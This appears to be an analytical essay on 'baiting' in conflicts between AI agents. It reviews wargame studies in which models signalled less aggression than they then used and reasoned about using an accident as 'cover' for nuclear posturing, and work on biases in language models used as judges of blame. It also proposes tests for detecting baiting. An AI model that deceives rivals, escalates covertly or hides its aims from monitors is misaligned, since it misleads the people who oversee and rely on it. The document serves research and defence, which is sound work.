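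Elbaum and Panter cite a study by Jensen and colleagues in which seven models were most aggressive when playing the United States or the United Kingdom. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found that models' behaviour changed with the framing, the legal norms and the structure of the coalition.

Some of Payne's prompts also encouraged escalation. He told the models in one scenario with a deadline that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2's median peak escalation score rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios.

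### Signals that didn't match actions

Payne measured deception by comparing each signal with the action that accompanied it. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Claude mostly did what it signalled when the stakes were low, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had signalled.

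An action counts as a match if it is within 50 points of the signal. This margin is wide at the lower end of the scale, where a formal protest is numbered 3 and a border incursion 50. A model that announced a protest and then sent troops across the border would count as honest. Minor provocations fall in this range, so the measure would miss the lies most useful for baiting.

A mismatch may also result from a change of mind or a mistake, so the models' private reasoning is better evidence of deception. After one of its actions escalated by accident, Claude wrote that this might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". No model told its rival that an escalation had been accidental, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so.

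Payne's claim that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint is less convincing. In his main example, the model held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign. But it signaled the campaign it had chosen on that same turn, and an accident then turned the campaign into all-out war. Payne leaves open whether the model had planned to exploit its reputation. If it had, the plan would be nearly the opposite of baiting, because a surprise attack depends on keeping the rival calm.

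### Apologies and what follows them

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano et al., 2026) compared what models say about fault with what they do next. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, pairing each model with a copy of itself. They told both agents how the last round had ended instead of letting them play it. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw the other's message and then chose whether to cooperate or defect.

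GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they hadn't. Mistral apologised even when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In the 30 such trials where the agents had no information about earlier rounds, both agents apologised and then both defected. An observer who read only their messages couldn't have told which agent had been wronged.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers the 30 trials per model in which the agent had defected against a partner that cooperated.

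| Model | Apologised and compensated | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Claude's apologies worked better without compensation, when both agents cooperated in 9 of 16 trials. The compensation may have mattered little because the experiment ended after the next move and the transferred points didn't affect any later payoff.

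Some agents promised to cooperate and then defected, but this wasn't necessarily deceit. In one exchange, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, which suggests it had confused the two options. The experiment shows that a model's apology can be a poor predictor of its next move. It doesn't show whether a model goaded into defecting would blame itself or the provocateur, because the agents received information about at most two rounds.

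### One remark about an overreaction

The closest thing to baiting that Payne reports is a model's remark, on the first turn of a game, that its unpredictable reputation would keep its rival guessing, "potentially causing them to overreact". Payne presents this as Gemini's reasoning, but in his footnote he cites a game between two copies of Claude. Neither side had moved yet, so the reputation must have come from the briefing, which described this leader as unpredictable and cunning. In the quoted remark, the model didn't state its aim.

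Gemini described its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool, but those words also come from the briefing. Payne points out that each model kept its distinctive style when playing either leader. This is good evidence that the models differ, but not that they would have thought of using their reputation this way without the briefing.

A model that provoked its opponent into overreacting would usually have been harmed by it, because the more aggressive side gains territory. The model also couldn't have won allies by being struck first. One scenario describes three allies who are watching, but they exist only in the text and can't send help or condemn anyone. It also describes them as ready to abandon a leader who looks weak, which gives a model a reason to look tough rather than wronged. Claude reasoned this way in another scenario, writing that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide" would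 see that pressure worked.

The tournament therefore provides little evidence about whether these models would bait a rival if they could gain from it. Payne has published the full results, including about 780,000 words of the models' reasoning, so other researchers could search them for further signs of baiting.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) includes a third party in its simulation, in which three agents repeatedly choose between risking peace and attacking first. Letting them exchange public messages reduced the share of games that ended in conflict to 42.5 per cent, and one side alone started a disproportionate share of the remaining wars. Successful baiting and ordinary aggression would both produce this pattern.

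### A test for baiting

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a design that other researchers could adapt. The model reads a fixed history of nine rounds in a crisis between two invented countries, then chooses the tenth move. The researchers vary only the language of the prompt, so any difference in the model's choices must come from the language.

A test for baiting could vary how a potential ally responds to an attack. The model would choose between doing nothing, committing a minor provocation that carries a small penalty, and attacking openly. In one version, the ally would help whichever side is attacked first, even if that side provoked the attack. In another, it would refuse to help a side that provoked the attack, and in a third, it would help nobody. The model would also see a history in which its rival either always retaliates against provocations or never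 does. A model that baits should choose the provocation much more often in the first version with a rival that retaliates than in any other condition.

The model should also predict the rival's response before it moves, as in Payne's games. If it provokes a rival that it expects to retaliate, that would suggest baiting rather than coercion. About 200 runs of each version would be enough to detect a rise in provocations from 10 to 20 per cent by the usual statistical standards.

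Researchers should run the test with both a neutral briefing and one that describes the leader as cunning. If the model baits its opponent only when the leader is described as cunning, it may just be acting out the description, although that would still matter to anyone who gives a working agent a similar role. Even the neutral briefing could suggest baiting, because an ally that helps whoever is attacked first is an obvious hint. Mentioning the ally among many other details of the crisis would weaken the hint.

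## Language models as judges of who is to blame

The observer whose judgment determines whether baiting benefits the provoker may be a language model. Developers use models to grade other agents, and the grades can become training rewards. People are also starting to use models for moderation, advice and dispute resolution.

Recording how much money a negotiator promises is fairly straightforward for a model. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, had a model do this for each reply in 1,049 negotiations between AI agents. Its two readings of the same reply agreed 98.4 per cent of the time. Settling a quarrel requires more interpretation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, used language models as mediators in simulations of 330 real Chinese civil disputes. A model then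 rated how far the parties agreed and how likely they still were to go to court.

In the earlier constructed example, with a target that strikes 70 per cent of the time, baiting benefits the provocateur only if observers detect fewer than about 22 per cent of provocations. A provocateur that can cut a model's detection rate from 40 to 20 per cent by changing how the conflict looks can therefore benefit from baiting without changing how it treats the target.

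### When the person affected is a woman

*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gender changes language models' verdicts on 11,270 conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and commenters vote on whether the narrator was in the wrong. Each post in the study has a narrator and one other party. GPT-4o rewrote every post to cover all four combinations of male and female narrators and other parties, without changing the conflict. Four models then judged each version.

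Switching one person's gender changed 5 to 19 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64 to 73 per cent of those changes favoured women. The table shows how the narrator's risk of blame changed when one party was a woman instead of a man.

| Model | Female narrator: odds of blame | Female narrator: share blamed | Female other party: odds of blame | Female other party: share blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
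| GPT-5 mini | × 0.65 | −1.6 points | × 9.2 | +8.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | × 0.48 | −1.0 points | × 8.1 | +3.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | × 0.74 | −0.9 points | × 3.5 | +2.6 points |
| Qwen-32B | × 0.91 | −1.1 points | × 2.7 | +9.4 points |

In every model, the other party's gender mattered more than the narrator's, although nobody had asked the models to judge the other party. In one post, the narrator refused to move near a partner's university because the degree didn't seem worth the cost. All four models cleared him when the partner was a man, but three blamed him when the partner was a woman.

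For GPT-5 mini, the ninefold increase in the odds of blaming a male narrator corresponds to a rise from 14 to 23 per cent in the share of male narrators it blamed. The change in odds looks larger because it describes the effect on a given conflict, and most conflicts are so one-sided that even a large change in the odds leaves the verdict the same.

Changing one partner's gender also turns a heterosexual couple into a same-sex one, or the reverse, which could explain part of the effect. The effect was smaller but still clear in the 6,855 posts that weren't about romantic partners, where a female other party multiplied the odds of blame by 2.1 to 4.2.

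The researchers had the models rate the other party on ten-point scales. Women received almost half a point more sympathy, and the models rated them as more reasonable and less responsible for the conflict. In most of the models, verdicts were more likely to turn against the narrator in the posts where sympathy rose most. This is a correlation, so something else may have changed both the ratings and the verdicts.

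The models also had to give the same answer whether only the narrator was at fault or everyone was, so some of the changed verdicts may mean shared blame. In one of these, on the university dispute, GPT-5 mini blamed both partners.

In a provoked attack, the person provoked is in the narrator's position and the provocateur is in the position of the person affected. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that a model would judge the same attack more harshly if the provocateur were a woman. If a female persona won more verdicts, training might lead an AI agent that can choose its own name to adopt one, even if the agent didn't understand why it worked. Both points are inferences, because they didn't single out conflicts that the affected person had provoked, and all the parties were human.

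### Intention, duty and control

Blame should depend on intention and control, not on gender. Yu and colleagues tested whether five factors from theories of human judgement influence language models. They asked 32 models to rate how responsible and how blameworthy a person was, on a four-level scale from "no" to "high", and compared the ratings with those of two psychologists. Grok-4.3 came closest, but it matched the psychologists only 58 per cent of the time. Agreement on everyday disputes may be lower, because the researchers dropped every question on which the two psychologists disagreed.

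The researchers examined the internal activity of five small models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, to see which factors influence the answers. They trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether, for example, the story described a deliberate act. Just before the model answered, they pushed its activity towards or away from "deliberate" and checked whether the rating rose or fell as the theories predict.

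A factor passed the test only if the push moved the rating in the predicted direction for significantly more than half of the questions. Intention and obligation (a duty to prevent the harm) had the most consistent effects, and passed in all five models for both responsibility and blame. Freedom from coercion also passed in all five, but less consistently. Foreknowledge affected both kinds of judgement in the Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models. Practical control over the outcome rarely passed, though it may still have a weaker influence that the test didn't detect.

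These findings are only partly relevant to baiting. Intention here means acting deliberately, so a patrol sent as bait and a routine patrol would both count as intentional. The researchers treated causation as part of each story's background and didn't test it separately. They also left out justification, which is the target's main defence when it says it was provoked.

### A prosecutor that plans its questions

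A party can also influence a judge by planning what the judge will hear. In *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test*, Aryan (2025) simulated a trial in which GPT-4o played the prosecutor, defendant and judge. In the invented case, the defendant was suspected of a crime against his former girlfriend, and the evidence included fingerprints, text messages and witnesses. After each question and answer, the judge could convict, acquit or let the questioning continue.

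Two prosecutors each prosecuted 100 trials on the same evidence. The naive prosecutor asked whatever question the model produced, while the strategic one simulated ten conversations and chose the question most likely to convince the judge. The strategic prosecutor won 64 per cent of its trials and the naive one won 27 per cent.

The extra convictions weren't necessarily mistakes, because the defendant was guilty and had instructions to conceal it. Aryan didn't test an innocent defendant. The judge's instructions also emphasised guilt if the defendant gave vague answers about the witnesses who had seen him. This was a weakness because the defendant's instructions encouraged evasion, so a prosecutor that looked ahead could have discovered that asking about the witnesses was enough to get a conviction.

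If the prosecutor won that way, its tactic was close to baiting, because it asked a proper question in order to draw a reaction that the judge would hold against the defendant. The adversary that beat KataGo through the scoring rules found a similar weakness. A less predictable judge might have reduced the 37-point gap, and one case isn't enough to tell how large the gap would usually be.

### One side of the story

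People often tell a chatbot about a quarrel without the other party present. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum in eleven ways and collected 129,156 verdicts from four models. Retelling a post in the third person changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, changed 7.5 per cent, about the same as when the models judged the same post again.

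Cheng and colleagues tested how language models respond to one-sided accounts of conflicts. When the researchers presented a conflict from opposing sides, the models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases.

Rewriting the post changed 50.6 per cent of the verdicts that blamed everyone, compared with 8.9 per cent of those that blamed only the other party. Shared blame is often the right verdict on baiting, so provocateurs may be able to escape their share of the blame by retelling events in their own favour.

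Talking with one party introduces a further bias. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, split 100 posts into pieces and revealed them one at a time to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one version the models only read the pieces, and in the other they advised a simulated user who told the story. The models rated the user less likely to be at fault when they were advising, and the difference was largest near the beginning. Larger models corrected much of this bias as they saw more evidence, while smaller ones tended to remain biased. By the end, conversation had made the models less accurate about users who were at fault and more accurate about users who weren't, so for most models the average error changed little.

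*What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested models on ambiguous social situations. In stories about teachers and students, the models sided with a first-person narrator in four of nine responses and never did so when the story was in the third person. This was the largest of several contrasts, and with so few responses it is weak evidence. More often, in 63 of 72 responses, the models used words such as "maybe" but still built the answer around one interpretation. A model that treated an ambiguous patrol this way would sound cautious but still base its answer on one explanation of why the patrol was there.

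### Appeals for sympathy

Presenting oneself as the injured party seems to help less than one might expect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that adding a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, about a man who had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea, adding that sentence made three of the four models blame him. A claim that the other party had done this kind of thing before was the most effective of the three additions meant to shift blame to them.

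In the experiment by Samanta and colleagues, the models replied more sympathetically to users who defended themselves and complained about the other person, but did not give them clearly better verdicts. A third model judged 72 per cent of the supportive replies to these users unwarranted by the evidence so far, compared with 56 per cent of those to users who blamed themselves. A transcript of such a conversation could mislead a later reader even if the model's verdict was sound.

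Sadab and colleagues also tested sympathy in their negotiations, but with money instead of blame. One agent held $100 and had instructions to keep as much as possible, while another asked for a donation. Agents that pleaded for one particular person obtained 19.8 per cent of the money, and those that pleaded for a group obtained 22.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47 per cent of the variation in how much it gave, compared with 2 per cent for the identity of the agent asking. If judging blame works similarly, the choice of judge may matter more than how well the parties argue. Aryan's trial suggests the opposite, perhaps because that judge had a specific weakness to exploit. Training can also change a judge's susceptibility. After Sadab and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive conversations,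 it gave away 84 per cent of its money, up from 12 per cent.

### Early and late provocations

None of these experiments on blame moved a provocation from early to late in a transcript, or gave a model both parties' accounts and then swapped their order. In Aryan's trial, the prosecutor always spoke first. Other researchers may have tested whether order affects blame, but the evidence described here supports only inferences about it.

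The claim that the other party had "done this kind of thing before" comes closest to a test of prior provocation. Its effect suggests that earlier conduct affects the models' judgments if someone mentions it. That could help a provoked target, but a provocateur could make the same claim about the target, and the models could not check it.

The bias towards the user early in a conversation suggests that a provocateur might gain by reporting the opponent's attack immediately, before anyone mentions what led to it. However, Samanta and colleagues kept each story in its original order, and the evidence against users who were at fault tended to come late. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of when the model received information from the effect of what that information was.

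van Nuenen and Sachdeva did measure the effect of order within the model's own answer. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts. It also reduced the share that blamed exactly one party from 71.0 to 67.2 per cent. Giving the models the story with no instructions at all had a much larger effect, and the share of answers blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. A provocateur who describes the attack to a chatbot without asking for a verdict is therefore unlikely to hear that it was to blame.

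## How to detect baiting and make it pay less

Baiting fails if the target holds back, or if observers learn of the provocation before they choose a side. Observers can also arrange their help so that a party gains nothing by being attacked, even if they never discover that it provoked the attack. Governments have tried some of these measures, but for AI agents nearly all of them are still proposals.

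| Measure | Who acts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, or answer in proportion | Target | Governments have tried it, and researchers have tested prompts for restraint on a small language model |
| Record the provocation and publish it | Target | The Philippines does this in its dispute with China |
| Announce an expected pretext in advance | Observer | The United States and Britain tried it in 2022 |
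| Give separate verdicts on instigation and reaction | Judge | The EU inquiry into the 2008 war in Georgia came close; a proposal for AI judges |
| Penalise provocation even if it fails | Judge | South Korean courts have done it; a proposal for AI judges |
| Compare an agent's behaviour with and without an observer who rewards victims | Developer | Proposal |

### What the target can do

Waiting gives the target time to calm down and gives observers time to find out what happened. In the earlier constructed example, investigators exposed 60 per cent of provocations, but only a quarter of those discoveries came early enough to matter, so baiting was worthwhile for the provocateur. If the target's delay means that half of the discoveries come early enough, the chance of timely discovery rises from 15 to 30 per cent, and the provocateur loses 0.37 on average.

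Ignoring the provocation may not be enough, because a government that would have sent a patrol anyway loses nothing if nobody shoots at it. With the same payoffs, a 10 per cent chance of retaliation and no risk of detection, the government still gains 0.3 on average by using the patrol as bait. If the target answers every patrol with a small sanction that lowers the sender's payoff by 1, the sender instead loses 0.7 on average. The sanction must stay below the level that observers would call an attack, so the target should choose it before a crisis begins.

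Restraint can also leave a target less prepared for a real attack. In January 2022 American officials warned Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that Russia planned to seize Kyiv. According to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study published by the US Army War College, Zelensky worried that full mobilisation would cause panic and let Vladimir Putin claim that Ukraine was provoking a fight. Ukraine held off on full mobilisation and gave Russia no attack to point to, but Russia invaded the following month anyway.

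A target should publish its evidence before it replies, because observers may dismiss anything it publishes afterwards as an excuse. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, describes how the Philippine government records and publicizes its clashes with China in waters the Philippines claims. ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, points out that whether the policy works depends on its goal. Philippine officials reported that China was sending fewer and smaller ships, and that nearly all supply missions to Philippine outposts had succeeded. But a Royal Australian Air Force briefing argues that publicity has failed to deter China and risks escalation, and The Diplomat's *The Philippines Should Take Note* (2024) sees diminishing returns against a country that doesn't care about its reputation. SeaLight's *Transparency has not "failed" the Philippines*, written by advocates of the policy,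 argues that China's persistence doesn't mean the policy has failed.

China probably wants control of these waters more than it wants the Philippines to attack, so the dispute is not a clear test of whether publicity works against baiting. Publicity should work better against a provocateur, because a provocateur needs observers' sympathy and so can't ignore its reputation.

Publicizing a provocation might also anger the target's own public and make restraint harder. *Denying the Obvious* reports three survey experiments in which Americans read about an attack by Iran or Qatar on US commercial ships. Everyone saw evidence of who was responsible, but people were less keen to escalate if the attacker denied it. A target can therefore publish its evidence and still hope that a denial will calm its public. A provocateur that denies responsibility to protect itself with observers may also calm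 the people it wants to enrage.

Developers can instruct AI agents to show restraint. When Elbaum and Panter had a small model think about de-escalation before acting in a simulated crisis, violent actions fell by more than 80 per cent and nuclear ones disappeared. The countries still became more hostile over the simulation's 14 days. The experiment also had no provocateur, who might have exploited the model's restraint to make a series of small gains.

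### Announcing the pretext in advance

In late 2021, American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Several allies doubted it. French and German officials questioned why Russia would invade, and some people at NATO feared that a strong response would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. President Joe Biden decided to make some of the intelligence public. Officials proposed items for release, and the agencies decided which they could declassify without revealing how they had obtained them.

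| Date | What American officials disclosed |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | A planned offensive with up to 175,000 troops |
| 14 January 2022 | Russian operatives ready to stage an attack on Russian forces or Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine |
| 20 January | Russian recruitment of current and former Ukrainian officials to take over the government |
| 3 February | A plan for a fake video of a Ukrainian massacre, with corpses and with actors playing mourners |
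| 17 February | A list of pretexts that Russia might use, including a fabricated bombing and the "discovery" of a mass grave |

The last of these warnings came from Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who told the UN Security Council that the invasion would begin with a manufactured pretext, according to Axios' *Blinken lays out Putin's playbook for Ukraine invasion at UN hearing* (2022). A person familiar with the thinking behind the campaign told Stars and Stripes (2022) that its main aim was to make people sceptical when false-flag operations took place, rather than to make them believe the warnings.

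Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, thinks the warnings may have stopped Russia from carrying out some of the plans. He adds that Russia may not have needed a pretext, or may have wanted one mainly for audiences outside the West. Russia didn't give up on pretexts, though. Jones reports that in the last days before the invasion, Russia blamed Ukraine for a car bombing in the east and falsely claimed that Ukraine was staging a radioactive incident.

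The effect of such warnings is hard to measure, because a warning that prevents an attack looks the same afterwards as a false alarm. The disclosures didn't prevent the invasion, although Jones thinks they probably disrupted and delayed it. American analysts had expected it around 16 or 17 February, and it began on the 24th. That fits a delay, but the analysts may just have got the date wrong.

The campaign's clearest success was with allies. Huminski concludes that it prepared them to respond faster once the invasion began but persuaded far fewer people outside the West. Even in Europe, American claims met distrust because of the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. Commercial satellite images helped by letting outsiders check where Russian troops were, though not what Russia's leaders intended. Each disclosure also gave Russia a clue about how the United States was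 spying on it.

Two studies suggest why it helps to reach observers early. *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions* (Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian, 2026) used survey experiments, run on the day Russia invaded Ukraine and two years later. It found that some false Russian justifications could lower support for sanctions and for military aid to Ukraine, especially if they were highly emotional. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (2024) tested fact-checks in five countries. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, mainly in Russia and Ukraine, but didn't change which side they supported. A correction may therefore come too late to change people's loyalties, though neither study was designed to compare early warnings with late corrections.

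Most of the pretexts in these warnings were false flags. Warning about baiting is harder because the target's attack will be real. Whoever issues the warning has to persuade observers in advance that any attack will be a response to something the provocateur did.

Aggressors can also misuse early warnings. In January 2022 the Pentagon's spokesman said that Russian agents were already inventing Ukrainian provocations to justify an invasion. Observers should therefore give more weight to specific claims they can check. The United States later adopted guidelines for such disclosures. According to The Strategist's *Presenting intelligence*, the guidelines require disclosures to be accurate, based on verifiable reporting and part of a broader plan.

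### Designing the judge

Developers who use an AI judge can decide what it reads, what questions it answers and what happens after its verdict. The further back the judge reads, the harder it is for a provocateur to hide the start of a quarrel. The judge only needs to read back as far as a provocation could still make the target strike. That may be days for an angry person, but a software agent that keeps a permanent record could retaliate months later.

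Longer windows also turn up more irrelevant grievances. Suppose one party has a 2 per cent chance each day of accidentally doing something that looks like a provocation. A judge who looks back a week will find at least one such act 13 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a judge who looks back 60 days. The judge therefore also needs evidence that the act made the attack more likely, which causal measures can help provide.

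The judge should read complete logs from both parties, and the platform should store them where neither party can edit them. Because language models have known biases, developers can remove names and genders, and can have the model judge the case twice, swapping the order of the parties' accounts. They might also let the judge read the agents' private reasoning, which can reveal a purpose that the actions don't. But if agents are penalized in training for what that reasoning shows, they may learn to leave their real aims out of it.

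The judge would then ask whether one party did something it expected to make the other escalate, and whether it would still have done it if it had been sure of no reaction. The judge would also ask whether the other party could have protected itself with a milder response. In the shared computer cluster example, the operator could find both that A flooded the queue to provoke B and that B didn't need to delete A's results.

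Each finding should have its own penalty. In the payoffs constructed earlier, a provocateur gains 1.1 on average if nobody detects the provocation. Suppose the judge still supports whoever suffers the first blow, but separately penalises any provocation it detects, whether or not the target strikes. If it detects 20 per cent of provocations, the penalty must exceed 5.5 to make baiting unprofitable. If it detects half, the penalty must exceed 2.2. Larger penalties also do more harm when the judge is wrong. If it wrongly finds provocation in 5 per cent of an innocent party's disputes, a penalty of 5.5 lowers that party's average payoff by about 0.28 per dispute.

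It may be better to remove the provocateur's gain. If the cluster's operator suspends B but gives B's share of the machines to teams other than A, A gains nothing, even if nobody notices that the flood was bait. The operator can still restore A's lost results. Allies can likewise help a country defend its old border without helping it conquer new land. This approach won't always work, because a referee can't send off one player without helping the other team, and some provocateurs only want to see a rival punished.

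### The danger of excusing aggressors

If judges excuse provoked attacks, every aggressor has a reason to claim provocation, as Hitler did in 1939. Judges can't eliminate this problem just by being careful, because those who accept more true claims usually accept more false ones too.

Suppose a judge hears 200 cases in which one party struck first. Every attacker claims provocation, but the other party had baited the attacker in only 60 cases, so 140 of the claims are false. A strict judge accepts 40 per cent of the true claims and 5 per cent of the false ones, while a lenient judge accepts 80 per cent and 25 per cent.

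| Judge | Provocations missed | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 36 of 60 | 7 of 140 |
| Lenient | 12 of 60 | 35 of 140 |

If the judge can blame only one party, accepting a false claim clears an aggressor and condemns an innocent victim. The lenient judge makes this mistake 28 more times than the strict one to catch 24 more provocations. Leniency is worthwhile only if missing a provocation is at least 1.2 times as bad as accepting a false claim.

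If the judge rules separately on the provocation and the attack, an attacker who convinces the judge that they were provoked still has to answer for the attack. False claims of provocation then do less damage, so the judge can accept more claims and catch more provocateurs. If separate verdicts halve the damage from a false claim, the lenient judge is the better choice when missing a provocation is at least about 0.6 times as bad as accepting a false claim under a single verdict.

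The lenient judge would still wrongly find 35 victims guilty of provocation, and aggressors who want to harm their victims' reputations would still have a reason to lie. It also seems unfair to punish a baited target as harshly as an unprovoked attacker. But if the judge halves the penalty for provoked attacks, aggressors can again reduce their average penalty by falsely claiming provocation. An aggressor who faces a penalty of 10 and lies to the lenient judge would receive 8.75 on average, compared with 7.5 if an accepted claim removed the penalty entirely.

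### Testing an agent with and without an observer

Developers could test an agent for baiting before deploying it by running pairs of episodes with the same starting position and opponent. Only one episode in each pair would include an observer that can reward whichever party is attacked first. The developers would decide beforehand which acts count as provoking, and the people or programs classifying the acts wouldn't know whether an episode had an observer.

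Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent commits a provoking act in 31 per cent of 200 episodes with an observer and 12 per cent of 200 episodes without one. The difference is 19 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 27. This interval is correct only if the episodes are independent. If many of them are near-copies of a few scenarios, each set of 200 might provide only as much information as 70 independent episodes, and the interval would widen to about 6 to 32.

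Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the agent may not be trying to get itself attacked. It might be provoking the opponent so that it looks tough in front of an audience. Or it might want something else from the opponent, such as territory, and take more risks because it expects help if things go wrong. The opponent might also become more hostile when an observer is present, and the agent might be reacting to that. Using an opponent that follows a fixed script in both kinds of episode would rule out this last explanation.

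Two follow-up tests could separate the remaining explanations. In one, the observer watches but can't reward anyone. In the other, the developers replay the episodes with the original observer and an opponent that the agent knows will hold back. The rate of provoking acts should change as follows:

| Explanation | Observer can't reward anyone | Opponent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants the opponent to attack | Falls | Falls |
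| The agent wants to look tough | Stays high | Stays high |
| The agent expects protection | Falls | Stays high |

An agent may have several of these motives, so the real results could fall between these patterns. If the results point to baiting, the developers can run the episodes again with a new judge that reads the full log and penalises provocation. If the new judge works, the rate should fall to 12 per cent or lower. A low rate in every version would be only weak evidence that the agent is safe, because it might have recognised the test or never met an opponent that was easy enough to provoke.
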